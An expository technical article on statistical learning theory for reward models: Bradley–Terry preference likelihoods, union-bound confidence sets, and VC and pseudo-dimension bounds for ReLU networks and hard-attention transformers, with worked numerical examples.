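# Parameter-Counting Capacity Bounds for Billion-Parameter Reward Models

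## Reward models, comparisons and the measurement of capacity

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring the response. Developers train it on comparisons, each recording which of two responses to a prompt someone preferred. They then use the scores to adjust a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores replace human judgment on far more responses than people will ever compare, so it matters how tightly the comparisons constrain the reward function. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons almost equally well but can give very different scores to other responses.

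Statistical learning theory bounds that disagreement in terms of the number of comparisons, n, and the capacity of the network, which is roughly how many different functions training could have produced. The standard measures of capacity grow with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Large reward models have billions of parameters, so a bound that counts them may be too loose to be informative.

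### Scores and comparisons

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, a transformer network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has already been trained to predict the next one. They replace the layer that predicts tokens with a linear map from an internal vector to one number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attaches this map to the vector at the last token, the position that draws on the whole response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range from 350 million parameters to a 70-billion-parameter backbone. The new output layer adds only thousands of parameters, so nearly all the capacity is in the transformer.

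Nobody observes a score. People supply choices, and the Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that connects the two. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training is maximum likelihood: the optimiser looks for parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in each comparison and y⁻ for the other one. The log-likelihood is

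$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$

Suppose the network scores one response 1.5 and the other 0.3. The gap is 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.769 that a person prefers the first. If the person does, the comparison adds log 0.769 = −0.263 to the log-likelihood. If the person picks the second, it adds log 0.231 = −1.463. (Logarithms are natural throughout, and the unit is the nat.)

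A rival reward function with a gap of 1.0 on the same pair does 0.05 nats worse on the first outcome and 0.15 nats better on the second. If 1.2 is the true gap, the true function outperforms its rival by an average of only 0.0037 nats per comparison, so one comparison hardly separates them.

The probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that shifting rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes no preference probability. Comparisons can therefore bound the error in a difference of rewards, but not in a single reward.

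*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's other assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single scalar determines them, and comparisons are independent. These assumptions often fail in practice, and independence matters most for counting purposes. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had people rank four to nine responses per prompt. Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons, which Lambert points out are highly correlated because they share the prompt. A theorem that treats them as independent observations overstates how much information they provide.

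Comparisons are also sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. This is too few to estimate N unrelated scores, which takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model can score new responses correctly only because the network can compute a limited set of functions and the comparisons narrow that set down. Capacity measures how much the network restricts the possible functions.

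### Why a guarantee has to cover the whole class

A reward function that guesses at random on each pair ranks all ten of ten comparisons correctly with probability 1/1,024, so a perfect record is decent evidence that a function chosen in advance does better than chance. Among 1,000 independent functions that guess at random, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 62%, so a perfect record is very little evidence if the function was chosen because it scored best out of 1,000.

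Training is a search of the second kind, because the optimiser selects a function after processing the data. A statement that holds for each fixed function separately need not hold for the selected one, so the guarantee has to hold simultaneously for every function the network could have become.

The union bound does this for a finite class. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let the class contain M reward functions, including the true one, r\*. For a fixed r, the likelihood ratio exp(ℓ(r) − ℓ(r\*)) has mean exactly 1 over people's random choices, so Markov's inequality bounds the probability that it is large. This gives the first line below, and summing over the class gives the second.

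$$P\big(\ell(r) - \ell(r^*) \ge \beta\big) \le e^{-\beta} \quad \text{for each fixed } r,$$

$$P\big(\text{some } r \text{ has } \ell(r) - \ell(r^*) \ge \beta\big) \le M e^{-\beta} = \delta \quad \text{when } \beta = \log M + \log(1/\delta).$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, no function in the class has a log-likelihood that exceeds the true reward function's by β or more. This β is the radius of the likelihood confidence set, which contains the reward functions whose log-likelihood is within β of the best. At δ = 0.05, the radius is 9.9 nats for a class of 1,000 functions and 16.8 nats for a class of a million. In the example above, the rival loses an average of 0.0037 nats per comparison, so its expected total shortfall would reach 16.8 nats after about 4,600 such comparisons.

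The bound depends on the number of candidate functions M only through log M, so even a million candidates add little to it. But a network with real-valued parameters can compute infinitely many functions, so log M is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Each capacity measure below replaces log M with a finite quantity.

### Counting labellings

A class of functions with yes-or-no outputs shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of the set. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) defines it through the growth function, which is the largest number of distinct labellings the class can produce on m inputs. The VC dimension is the largest m for which that number is 2^m.

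A threshold classifier on a line answers yes if x is greater than t. A single point can get either label, depending on t, but with two points, no choice of t gives yes on the left and no on the right. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and on m points the class produces only m + 1 of the 2^m possible labellings.

Linear classifiers on two features label points on one side of a line positive and the rest negative. They can shatter the three corners of a triangle, but they cannot shatter any four points. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. The VC dimension is therefore 3. For k features, it is k + 1. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves this using the fact that any k + 2 points, each with a constant 1 appended,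 are linearly dependent.

In both examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters (one threshold in the first, two weights and a constant in the second). This equality is specific to simple classes. In deep networks the VC dimension can be larger than the number of parameters by a factor of roughly the depth.

By Sauer's lemma, a class with finite VC dimension v produces at most (en/v)^v labellings of n inputs when n is at least v. For linear functions of two features and 100,000 inputs, the logarithm of this bound is about 34 nats, compared with about 69,000 for all possible labellings. The lemma therefore lets a union bound handle an infinite class, although the proof needs some extra work because the labellings depend on the data. When v exceeds n, the lemma doesn't help, because the class may produce all 2^n labellings, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to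 n.

Reward models output real numbers, so the pseudo-dimension, written d, is used to measure their capacity. A class of functions shatters m inputs if there is a threshold for each input such that, for every pattern of above and below, some function in the class has outputs that fit the pattern. The pseudo-dimension is the largest m for which the class shatters some set of m inputs. The functions x − t have pseudo-dimension 1 because changing t moves the output at every input in the same direction, so "above at the first, below at the second" and its reverse cannot both occur. Linear functions of two features with an intercept have pseudo-dimension 3.

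Bartlett and colleagues give the VC dimension and pseudo-dimension of a network of fixed architecture as equal. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly weaker form, which treats the threshold as an extra input with its own weight. Whether the output exceeds the threshold is then a yes/no question about a network with one more weight, a negligible difference at a billion weights.

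The fat-shattering dimension is stricter because it requires each output to be above or below its threshold by at least a margin γ. For example, constant functions with values between 0 and 1 can do this at one input if γ is at most 1/2, but at none if γ is larger. The fat-shattering dimension never exceeds the pseudo-dimension, as Achour and colleagues note, and it can be far smaller.

### Counting functions up to a tolerance

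The other approach counts nearly identical functions as one. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them.

For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 with uniformly distributed inputs, let the distance between two functions be the share of inputs on which they disagree. At ε = 0.1, the five thresholds 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover. If the distance were instead the largest disagreement at any single input, two different thresholds would always be at distance 1, and no finite cover would exist.

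The linear functions w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with features and coefficients all between −1 and 1, can be covered even under the stricter distance. A grid of 3/ε values per coefficient is fine enough that rounding each coefficient changes the output by at most ε/3, so (3/ε)³ functions cover the class. At ε = 0.1 the cover has 27,000 members and a log covering number of 10.2 nats. Halving ε adds 3 log 2, or about 2.1 nats. The logarithm is therefore close to the number of parameters times log(1/ε), and the same pattern holds in much larger classes.

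The bracketing number instead counts brackets, which are pairs of lower and upper functions, at most ε apart, that enclose every function between them. For thresholds at ε = 0.1, the bracket with thresholds 0.3 and 0.2 encloses every threshold in between, and ten such brackets enclose the whole class. For the linear functions, shifting each of the 27,000 members of the cover up and down by 0.1 gives brackets 0.2 wide.

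Two functions that are close in probability can be far apart in log-likelihood, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit as the probability goes to zero. Brackets avoid this problem because the upper function's likelihood is at least that of every function in its bracket. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define the brackets on preference probabilities and take ε = 1/n. The upper function's probabilities for the two choices can then sum to more than 1, but to no more than 1 + 1/n. Over n comparisons, the likelihood ratio in the union bound averages at most (1 + 1/n)^n, which is below e. Replacing a finite class with an infinite one thus turns log M into the log bracketing number and adds at most one nat.

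For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues bound the log bracketing number by a constant times the number of features times a logarithmic factor that depends on 1/ε and the maximum sizes of the features and coefficients. They add that the bracketing and covering numbers are of the same order for preferences, because a preference has only two outcomes.

### One network, two outputs

The measures so far describe a network that scores one response, but the likelihood depends on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Computing this difference takes two passes through the network, which doubles the computation. Both passes use the same W parameters, so a single setting of them determines the difference for every prompt and pair of responses.

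A covering argument shows that comparing pairs of outputs adds little to the capacity bound. Suppose a finite set of networks covers the class to within ε/2 at every input. Each difference of two outputs then lies within ε of the corresponding difference in the cover. The logistic function has slope at most 1/4, so the preference probabilities agree to within ε/4. Widening each probability in the cover by ε/4 in both directions gives a bracket of total width ε, summed over the two outcomes. The number of functions in the cover stays the same, and the change in tolerance enters the bound only through a logarithm.

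Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for networks that score fixed embeddings, with covers of log-probabilities instead of probabilities. They show that an ε/4 cover of one network yields an ε cover of the pairwise class. The exponent in their bound is the number of non-zero parameters in a single network, plus one. They also consider feeding both responses into one larger network. The theory would allow this, but such a network does not score each response separately, and the preference it outputs need not reverse when the responses are swapped.

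*Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) does not exploit the sharing. It builds its predictor from two copies of one network with the inputs swapped and counts the weights of both. The resulting bound is still valid, because ignoring the sharing can only enlarge the class, but the parameter count is twice what it needs to be. Shared weights can also be counted once when bounding the VC dimension. Bartlett and colleagues state their upper bound for networks in which every connection has its own weight, but their argument counts regions in parameter space, and a second copy with shared weights adds no dimensions to that space. The second copy does double the number of computing units, but the bound depends on that number only logarithmically. Going from one billion units to two billion raises log₂ of the number from about 30 to 31.

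### From parameters to width

A bound on what the comparisons establish now takes four steps.

1. **Parameters to capacity.** Take the number of parameters W, the number of layers L and, for a transformer, the input length T in tokens, and bound the pseudo-dimension d.
2. **Capacity to covering number.** Convert d into a log covering number, typically about d times a logarithm of 1/ε.
3. **Covering number to radius.** Put that logarithm (or its bracketing counterpart) in the place of log M, add log(1/δ), and obtain β up to a constant.
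4. **Radius to width.** Work out how far apart two reward functions can be on a new pair of responses when both lie within β of the best log-likelihood on n comparisons.

Steps 1 and 2 are routine in statistics. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) completes them in a few lines for networks that estimate causal effects. Step 4 involves n, the slope of the logistic function, and whether the comparisons resemble the new pair at all.

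The width should be compared with the range that holds without any comparison data. Let R be the largest absolute difference in reward that the class allows between two responses. Two reward functions in the class can then disagree about a difference by at most 2R. A bound above 2R is true but vacuous, because it excludes nothing. Each step in the chain replaces a quantity with one at least as large, so slack builds up, and a vacuous width may reflect loose inequalities, too few comparisons, or both.

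## Piecewise-linear networks: why capacity grows as parameters times depth

Counting parameters does not by itself bound capacity. The functions that label a number x positive when sin(ax) is positive have a single parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, a textbook fact that *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) restates. For well-chosen inputs, the digits of a can encode any list of labels, however long, and the sign of sin(ax) recovers each label.

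A bound therefore needs some limit on how often the output can change sign as the parameters vary. Polynomials have such a limit, since a polynomial of degree D in one variable crosses zero at most D times. The limit extends to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. For ReLU networks, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at most a constant times WL log W. They also prove that, for given W and L, some network has a VC dimension of at least a constant times WL log(W/L).

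### Dividing up parameter space

The proof of the upper bound holds the inputs fixed and varies the parameters. Bartlett and colleagues use a toy network of two ReLUs, here with ReLU(z) standing for the larger of z and 0:

$$y = w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + w_4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x).$$

When x = 1 and both w₁ and w₂ are negative, both units are off and y = 0. If only w₁ is positive, y = w₁w₃. If only w₂ is positive, y = w₂w₄. If both are positive, y = w₁w₃ + w₂w₄. The signs of w₁ and w₂ divide parameter space into four regions, and within each region the output is a fixed polynomial of degree at most 2. Larger networks behave the same way, with far more regions and higher degrees.

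To count labellings, one has to count regions and then count the sign patterns the polynomials can produce inside each of them. Warren's theorem, which Hugh Warren proved in 1968 and later authors sharpened slightly, handles both. Take m polynomials of degree at most D in w variables, with w no larger than m, and record which of them are positive at each point. The number of different records is at most

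$$2\left(\frac{2emD}{w}\right)^{w}.$$

The theorem's bound has the number of variables in the exponent and the number of polynomials only in the base. For example, 100 straight lines in the plane (100 polynomials of degree 1 in two variables) form at most 5,051 regions. The theorem's bound is about 148,000, which is 29 times higher but still far below the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns that 100 unrelated signs could form.

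### Multiplying over the layers

Fix m inputs, and let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i. The last layer is a single unit that outputs its weighted sum without the ReLU, as in a reward model.

In layer 1, each unit's weighted sum on each input is a polynomial of degree 1 in that layer's parameters. There are k₁m of these sums, and Warren's theorem bounds the number of regions of parameter space in which all their signs stay constant. Within each region, every first-layer unit stays either on or off for a given input, outputting its weighted sum if on and zero if off.

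The sums in layer 2 multiply those outputs by new weights, so within a region they are polynomials of degree 2 in the parameters of both layers. Applying the theorem again, inside each existing region, divides it into smaller ones where every second-layer unit is also on or off for each input. The process repeats up to the output, whose sign is the label. At layer i the sums have degree i and depend on Wᵢ parameters, where Wᵢ counts everything in layers 1 to i. Each layer multiplies the count by at most one Warren factor, so the number of labellings of m inputs satisfies

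$$\Pi(m) \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} 2\left(\frac{2e\,m\,i\,k_i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i}.$$

If the network shatters the m inputs, it produces all 2^m labellings, so 2^m cannot exceed the right-hand side. The left side of that comparison doubles with every additional input, while the right side grows only as a power of m, so beyond some m shattering is impossible. Bartlett and colleagues solve for that point. Let R\* be the sum of i·kᵢ over the layers (they write R, which in reward modelling is the largest difference in reward). Their effective depth is

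$$\bar L = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{L} W_i,$$

and for ReLU networks with more than two units the result is

$$\text{VC dimension} \le L + \bar L\,W \log_2\!\big(4eR^{*}\log_2(2eR^{*})\big).$$

The effective depth never exceeds L, and R\* is at most L times the number of units, which gives the order WL log W.

### A network with 2,817 parameters

Take 20 input features, three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and one output.

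| Layer | Units | Parameters in the layer | Parameters so far (Wᵢ) | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 672 | 672 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,056 | 1,728 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 1,056 | 2,784 | 3 |
| Output | 1 | 33 | 2,817 | 4 |

The second-to-last column adds up to 8,001, so the effective depth is 8,001/2,817, or 2.84. R\* is 32 + 64 + 96 + 4 = 196, and the logarithm is 14.39. The bound is therefore 4 + 8,001 × 14.39, or about 115,100, which is 41 times the number of parameters.

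Some of that looseness comes from simplifying the algebra. With m = 100,000, the product over layers is about 2^101,100, which exceeds 2^100,000, so it doesn't rule out shattering. With m = 102,000, the product is about 2^101,300, which is less than 2^102,000, so shattering is impossible. The crossing point is near m = 101,200, so using the closed formula loosens the bound by about 14%.

A preference dataset with 100,000 comparisons is a respectable size, but the VC bound for a network with fewer than 3,000 parameters is already above 100,000. Sauer's lemma then puts no restriction on how the network could label the data.

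### Where the depth comes from

Depth enters the product twice, with very different effects. The degree i has little effect because it is inside the logarithm; replacing every degree in the example with 1 would lower the bound by only 8%.

The exponents matter much more. A first-layer weight affects the sums in every layer, so it is one of the variables each time the regions split. In a four-layer network it contributes to four exponents, while an output weight contributes to one. Effective depth is the average number of exponents a parameter contributes to.

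Threshold units, which output 1 if their sum is positive and 0 otherwise, don't have this repetition. Within a region that fixes which units fire, their outputs are constant, so small changes to the lower weights have no further effect. The sums in the next layer are then polynomials of degree 1 in that layer's own parameters alone. The regions still split L times, but each parameter is a variable in only one of the splits, so the exponents add up to W instead of L̄W, and the bound is of order W log W at any depth. For threshold units in the same 2,817-parameter architecture, the formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives about 37,200, roughly a third of the ReLU figure.

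A ReLU network with a single hidden layer of 128 units on the same 20 features also has 2,817 parameters. Its effective depth is 1.95 and its bound is about 75,500, so spreading the same parameters over three hidden layers raises the bound by about half.

A network with the same number of parameters in every layer has an effective depth of (L + 1)/2, which halves the crude bound for deep networks but leaves it proportional to depth. The effective depth is close to 1 when most of the parameters are near the output and close to L when most are near the input. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that parameters near the input do add more capacity, and their worst-case construction has most of its parameters there.

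### Packing labels into the digits of a weight

Bartlett and colleagues construct ReLU networks that shatter sets nearly as large as the upper bound allows, so the bound's growth with depth is not just the result of a loose proof.

The inputs are the cells of a table with n rows and m columns. Each input consists of two one-hot vectors, one indicating the cell's row and the other its column. A labelling assigns 0 or 1 to each of the mn cells, and the network must be able to reproduce every possible labelling.

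The network stores each row's labels as one number. If the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, they become the binary fraction 0.1011, or 0.6875 in decimal. The n fractions are the weights of the first layer, and multiplying them by the row vector selects the fraction for the right row. The remaining layers recover its digits and output the one in the right column. Changing the third label to 0 only requires changing that row's weight to 0.1001, or 0.5625 in decimal.

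Repeated doubling recovers the binary digits of 0.6875. The number is at least 1/2, so its first digit is 1. Doubling it and subtracting that digit leaves 0.375, which is below 1/2, so the second digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.75, so the third digit is 1. Doubling and subtracting 1 leaves 0.5, so the fourth digit is also 1.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at exactly 1/2. It doesn't need to, because distinct fractions with m binary digits are at least 2^−m apart, and the function can rise from 0 to 1 in the gap between two of them. Bartlett and colleagues fit the rise into an interval of width 2^−(m+2), which requires weights as large as 2^(m+2).

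Each digit takes a fixed number of layers to recover, so with L layers a weight can store a number of labels proportional to L. Most of the W parameters can be used this way, which gives capacity of order WL. Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir (1998) had already established this bound in *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*. The later construction adds the logarithmic factor by extracting r digits at a time. Each block of r digits takes five layers, which test in parallel which of 2^r equal intervals contains the number. Each extra digit doubles the number of intervals to test, so r can grow only like log(W/L).

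Their theorem gives exact layer and parameter counts, so it can be worked out for the same 2,817 parameters. (The input vectors are much longer than 20 features here, because they have one position for each row and column.)

| Layers | Digits read at once | Labels per weight | Weights storing labels | Inputs shattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 2,271 | 11,355 |
| 28 | 3 | 15 | 2,155 | 32,325 |
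| 108 | 2 | 42 | 1,429 | 60,018 |

Going from 8 layers to 28 nearly triples the capacity with the same number of parameters. The gain from 28 to 108 layers is smaller because the layers that recover the digits use half the parameters.

The VC dimension of these networks is many times their parameter count, so no better proof can remove the depth factor from a bound that holds for every ReLU network of a given size. The constants are much less tight. For the 8-layer network in the table, the upper bound is about 396,000, some 35 times the number of inputs the construction shatters. "Nearly tight" also refers to the worst architecture for each W and L. The upper bound holds for every architecture, but an ordinary one could have much less capacity than the constructed ones, and we could not tell from the theorem.

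Digit-packing cannot close the remaining gap between log W and log(W/L). Bartlett and colleagues prove this using the last binary digit of a whole number, which alternates between 0 and 1 as the number increases. From 0 to 2^m − 1, the digit changes 2^m − 1 times, and a piecewise-linear function needs a separate piece for each change. A network with one input has at most (CW/L)^L pieces for some constant C, so m is at most of order L log(W/L). In realistic networks, L is far smaller than W, so the two logarithms are of the same order.

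### What the construction asks of the weights

A weight that stores 42 labels needs 42 correct binary digits. An error in the last digit flips a label, and recovering that digit takes weights of around 2⁴⁴, or 18 trillion. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so it can store at most 16 labels, regardless of the rest of the network.

Other constructions need high precision too. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) prove that shattering N inputs with only about √N parameters requires about √N bits per weight, up to logarithmic factors. For a million inputs, that is roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) notes the same tradeoff between the number of weights and the bits per weight in function approximation theory.

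The result does not depend much on the artificial choice of inputs in the shattered set. The VC dimension requires only one set of inputs that the network can label arbitrarily, and preference data does not consist of rows and columns of a table. However, Vardi and colleagues show that a ReLU network 12 units wide can memorise any N labelled points that are not too close together, using about √N parameters. Their network projects the points onto a line and sorts them into blocks. For each block it stores two long integers, one containing the positions of the points strung together and the other containing their labels. Given an input, it selects the integers for that block, extracts the positions in turn until it finds a match, and outputs the corresponding label.

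Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extend this to networks whose width and depth can vary. For suitable choices of the two, a network with width² × depth² of order N can memorise any N points whose separation shrinks no faster than a power of 1/N. A fully connected network has roughly width² × depth parameters, so the number of points it can memorise again scales as parameters times depth, this time for ordinary data.

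This result depends on the separation condition. If the distance between points can shrink exponentially in N, Yang and Yang find that memorising N points takes width² × depth of order N, so the parameter count must grow in proportion to N and depth helps only by adding parameters. Distinguishing such close points uses up the digits that would otherwise store labels. Two different texts differ in at least one token, so exponentially close encodings are probably not a concern for reward models.

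It is much less clear whether training could find such weights. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard gradient methods can memorise a dataset using far fewer parameters than examples. Capacity bounds do not depend on the answer, because they cover every function that some setting of the parameters produces, including functions no optimiser would reach.

### From labels to scores

The region count applies to the sign of the output, whereas the pseudo-dimension concerns whether a score f(x) exceeds a threshold t. If we connect t to the output unit as an extra input with weight −1, the enlarged network outputs f(x) − t, which is positive exactly when f(x) exceeds t. If the original network shatters a set of inputs with thresholds, the enlarged network shatters the corresponding pairs (x, t) in the ordinary sense. The pseudo-dimension of the original network is therefore at most the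 VC dimension of the enlarged one.

The new weight is in the last layer, so it adds 1 to a single Wᵢ. In the 2,817-parameter example, the sum of the Wᵢ rises from 8,001 to 8,002 and the bound from about 115,119 to 115,133. Achour and colleagues need only one extra weight because they allow connections that skip layers. The 2019 journal version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper allows for an extra layer as well. In that version, this inequality replaces the preprint's claim that the two dimensions are equal. At the depth of a large language model, one more layer changes the bound by a few percent at most.

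Scoring two responses with the same weights and subtracting costs a little more, raising the bound in the example by about 8%, to 124,000.

### Other activation functions

ReLU networks are an intermediate case. The table gives orders of growth, with U for the total number of units.

| Activation | Upper bound | Reached by some network |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant (thresholds) | W log W | W log W |
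| Piecewise linear (ReLU) | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial, degree 2 or more | WL² + WL log W, or WU | WL log(W/L) |

The extra factor of L in the last row comes from the degree of the polynomials. If each unit squares its sum, the degree grows exponentially with the number of layers, so its logarithm is proportional to depth. In the ReLU example, the degree increased the bound by only 8%. Nobody has shown that the extra factor is necessary, and digit-packing can't be used to show it.

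The alternative bound, WU, uses a method that Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum published in 1995. They write the label as a logical formula built from polynomial inequalities in the parameters and inputs. If the formula has s distinct inequalities of degree at most D, the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(8eDs). A ReLU network may need around 3^U inequalities, because each unit can be on or off for every on/off pattern of the units before it. The logarithm of 3^U is a multiple of U, so the bound grows roughly as WU. For the 2,817-parameter network, it is about 934,000, eight times the layer-by-layer bound. The WU bound is the smaller of the two for higher-degree activations in narrow, very deep networks.

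Goldberg and Jerrum proved a bound of order W² for networks. This agrees with Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, who found that capacity grows as W log W when the number of layers is fixed and as W² when it is unlimited, because a network can have about as many layers as parameters. These older bounds are still used for activations of higher degree. For example, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses the bounds W² and L²W ln(2W) for networks whose units raise the ReLU to a power.

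Capacity is much harder to bound for networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, because their outputs are not polynomials in the parameters in any region, so Warren's theorem does not apply. In the 1990s, Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre obtained polynomial bounds by using a theorem that limits the number of solutions of equations involving exponentials. The general bound for sigmoid networks is of order W²U². For 2,817 parameters and 97 units, W²U² is about 75 billion before any constant, compared with 115,000 for the same network with ReLUs. No known construction comes close to the sigmoid bound, so most of the difference may come from the proof technique. Bounding a transformer's capacity involves the same difficulty, because its attention layers also contain exponentials.

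## Transformers: attention, input length and the cost of softmax

A transformer keeps one vector for each of its T input tokens, and each layer updates these vectors in two stages. In one stage, a feed-forward network processes each vector separately. If this network uses ReLUs, the region count for ReLU networks applies directly. The other stage is attention, the only place where information passes between tokens, and it requires a separate count.

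An attention head applies linear maps to each vector to produce a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the inner product of the query at i and the key at j. Softmax attention, the kind used in deployed models, gives position i an average of the values, weighted in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. Hard attention, which theorists often study, gives it the value with the highest score, or the unweighted average of the top-scoring values if several tie. In most language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, which is called causal masking.

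Take a head with three parameters, a for queries, b for keys and v for values, and let the tokens be the numbers 2, 5 and 1. The last token has query a, and the keys are 2b, 5b and b, so its scores are 2ab, 5ab and ab. With hard attention it receives 5v if ab is positive, v if ab is negative, and 8v/3 if ab is zero. The sign of one polynomial divides the parameter space, and the output is a polynomial in each piece, just as with ReLUs. With softmax attention it receives

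$$v\,\frac{2e^{2ab}+5e^{5ab}+e^{ab}}{e^{2ab}+e^{5ab}+e^{ab}},$$

which is not a polynomial in the parameters on any region, however small.

### Score comparisons as switches

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of transformers with hard attention and ReLU feed-forward layers is at most a constant times LW log(TW). The proof adds one step per layer to the ReLU argument. The positions that hard attention selects depend only on the signs of the differences between pairs of scores, where a zero difference is a tie. Once the switches in earlier layers are fixed, each difference is a polynomial in the parameters. Within a region where all these signs are constant, attention averages the values at a fixed set of positions, so its output is still a polynomial in the parameters.

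A position that attends to i positions requires i(i − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which adds up to (T + 1)T(T − 1)/6 per head over T tokens. With 4,096 tokens, each head makes 11.5 billion comparisons, so a layer with 32 heads makes 367 billion for a single input. A feed-forward layer with 14,000 ReLUs has only 57 million switches on the same input.

The extra switches cost little because they enter only the base of Warren's bound. Each layer now multiplies the region count by two Warren factors, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network. The degrees stay low, rising by a constant per layer, although a score difference has about twice the degree of the vectors it compares because it multiplies a query by a key. The cube of T therefore enters the bound as 3 log T. If the network shatters N inputs, the proof gives

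$$N \le C\,WL\,(\log N + \log T + \log L)$$

for some constant C, and solving for N gives the order LW log(TW).

This result concerns the sign of a linear function of the final vector at the last position, and a reward model's score is a linear function of that vector. As with ReLU networks, the same bound holds for the pseudo-dimension, and comparing two responses raises the bound only slightly.

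### Storing labels in the context

Yang and colleagues also prove that, for given L, W and T with W at least a constant times L, some hard-attention transformer has a VC dimension of at least a constant times LW log(TW/L). Part of this lower bound comes from the digit-packing ReLU networks, since a transformer can ignore every token but the last and act as an ordinary ReLU network. The part that depends on T needs a different construction, which uses the context as a lookup table.

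Suppose T is 5. The first four positions are numbered 0 to 3, and each holds the two binary digits of its own number, so every possible pair of labels appears in one of them. To assign a pair of labels, the network only has to store the position that holds that pair. With the lowest digit first, the labels 1 and 0 are at position 1, and the labels 1 and 1 are at position 3.

One weight can store several of these addresses. In base 2T, which is 10 here, the addresses 1 and 3 are stored as 1.3. In the first layer, the last token gives position t the score 2 × 1.3 × t − t², which is 0, 1.6, 1.2 and −1.2 for the four positions. Position 1 scores highest because 1 is the whole number nearest to 1.3. The head returns the address and the requested digit. The feed-forward network then subtracts 1 from 1.3 and multiplies by 10 to get 3, the address for the second layer. Each shattered input specifies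 which weight to use, which layer's lookup to report, and which digit to read.

In general, a lookup retrieves ⌊log₂(T − 1)⌋ labels and a weight stores one address per layer. With 4,096 tokens and 32 layers, that is 11 labels per lookup and 352 per weight. An 8-billion-parameter network could shatter 280 billion inputs even if only one in ten of its weights stored addresses. The weights again need extreme precision, because 32 addresses in base 8,192 take 416 bits. The inputs are also artificial, because Yang and colleagues choose the vectors at every position directly and don't require that a tokeniser could produce them.

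With this construction, Yang and colleagues show that log T, where T is the input length, multiplies LW in the bound. In 2022 Benjamin Edelman and colleagues had shown that capacity grows at least as fast as log T when the number of parameters is fixed, but log T might have been merely added to the total, which would have made it negligible. Doubling the input length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens still raises LW log(TW) by only about 2% for an 8-billion-parameter network. Yang and colleagues obtain a similar bound for a network that writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, with T replaced by the combined length of the input and the generated text.

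### Why exponentials break the count

Warren's theorem does not apply to softmax attention or sigmoid units because their outputs contain exponentials. Sums of exponentials can still change sign only a limited number of times. For example, a + bx plus ten terms of the form c·exp(λx) is zero at no more than 11 values of x, unless it is zero everywhere.

For systems with many variables and equations, the standard tool is a theorem by Askold Khovanskii, which bounds the number of connected pieces of the solution set. Here the bound depends mainly on q, the number of different exponentials in the system, through a factor of 2^(q(q−1)/2). *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the full formula. For the one-variable example with ten exponentials, it gives 2⁵⁵, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, while the true maximum is 11. The comparison is a little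 unfair because the theorem is much more general, but it suggests that the quadratic exponent may be a large overestimate.

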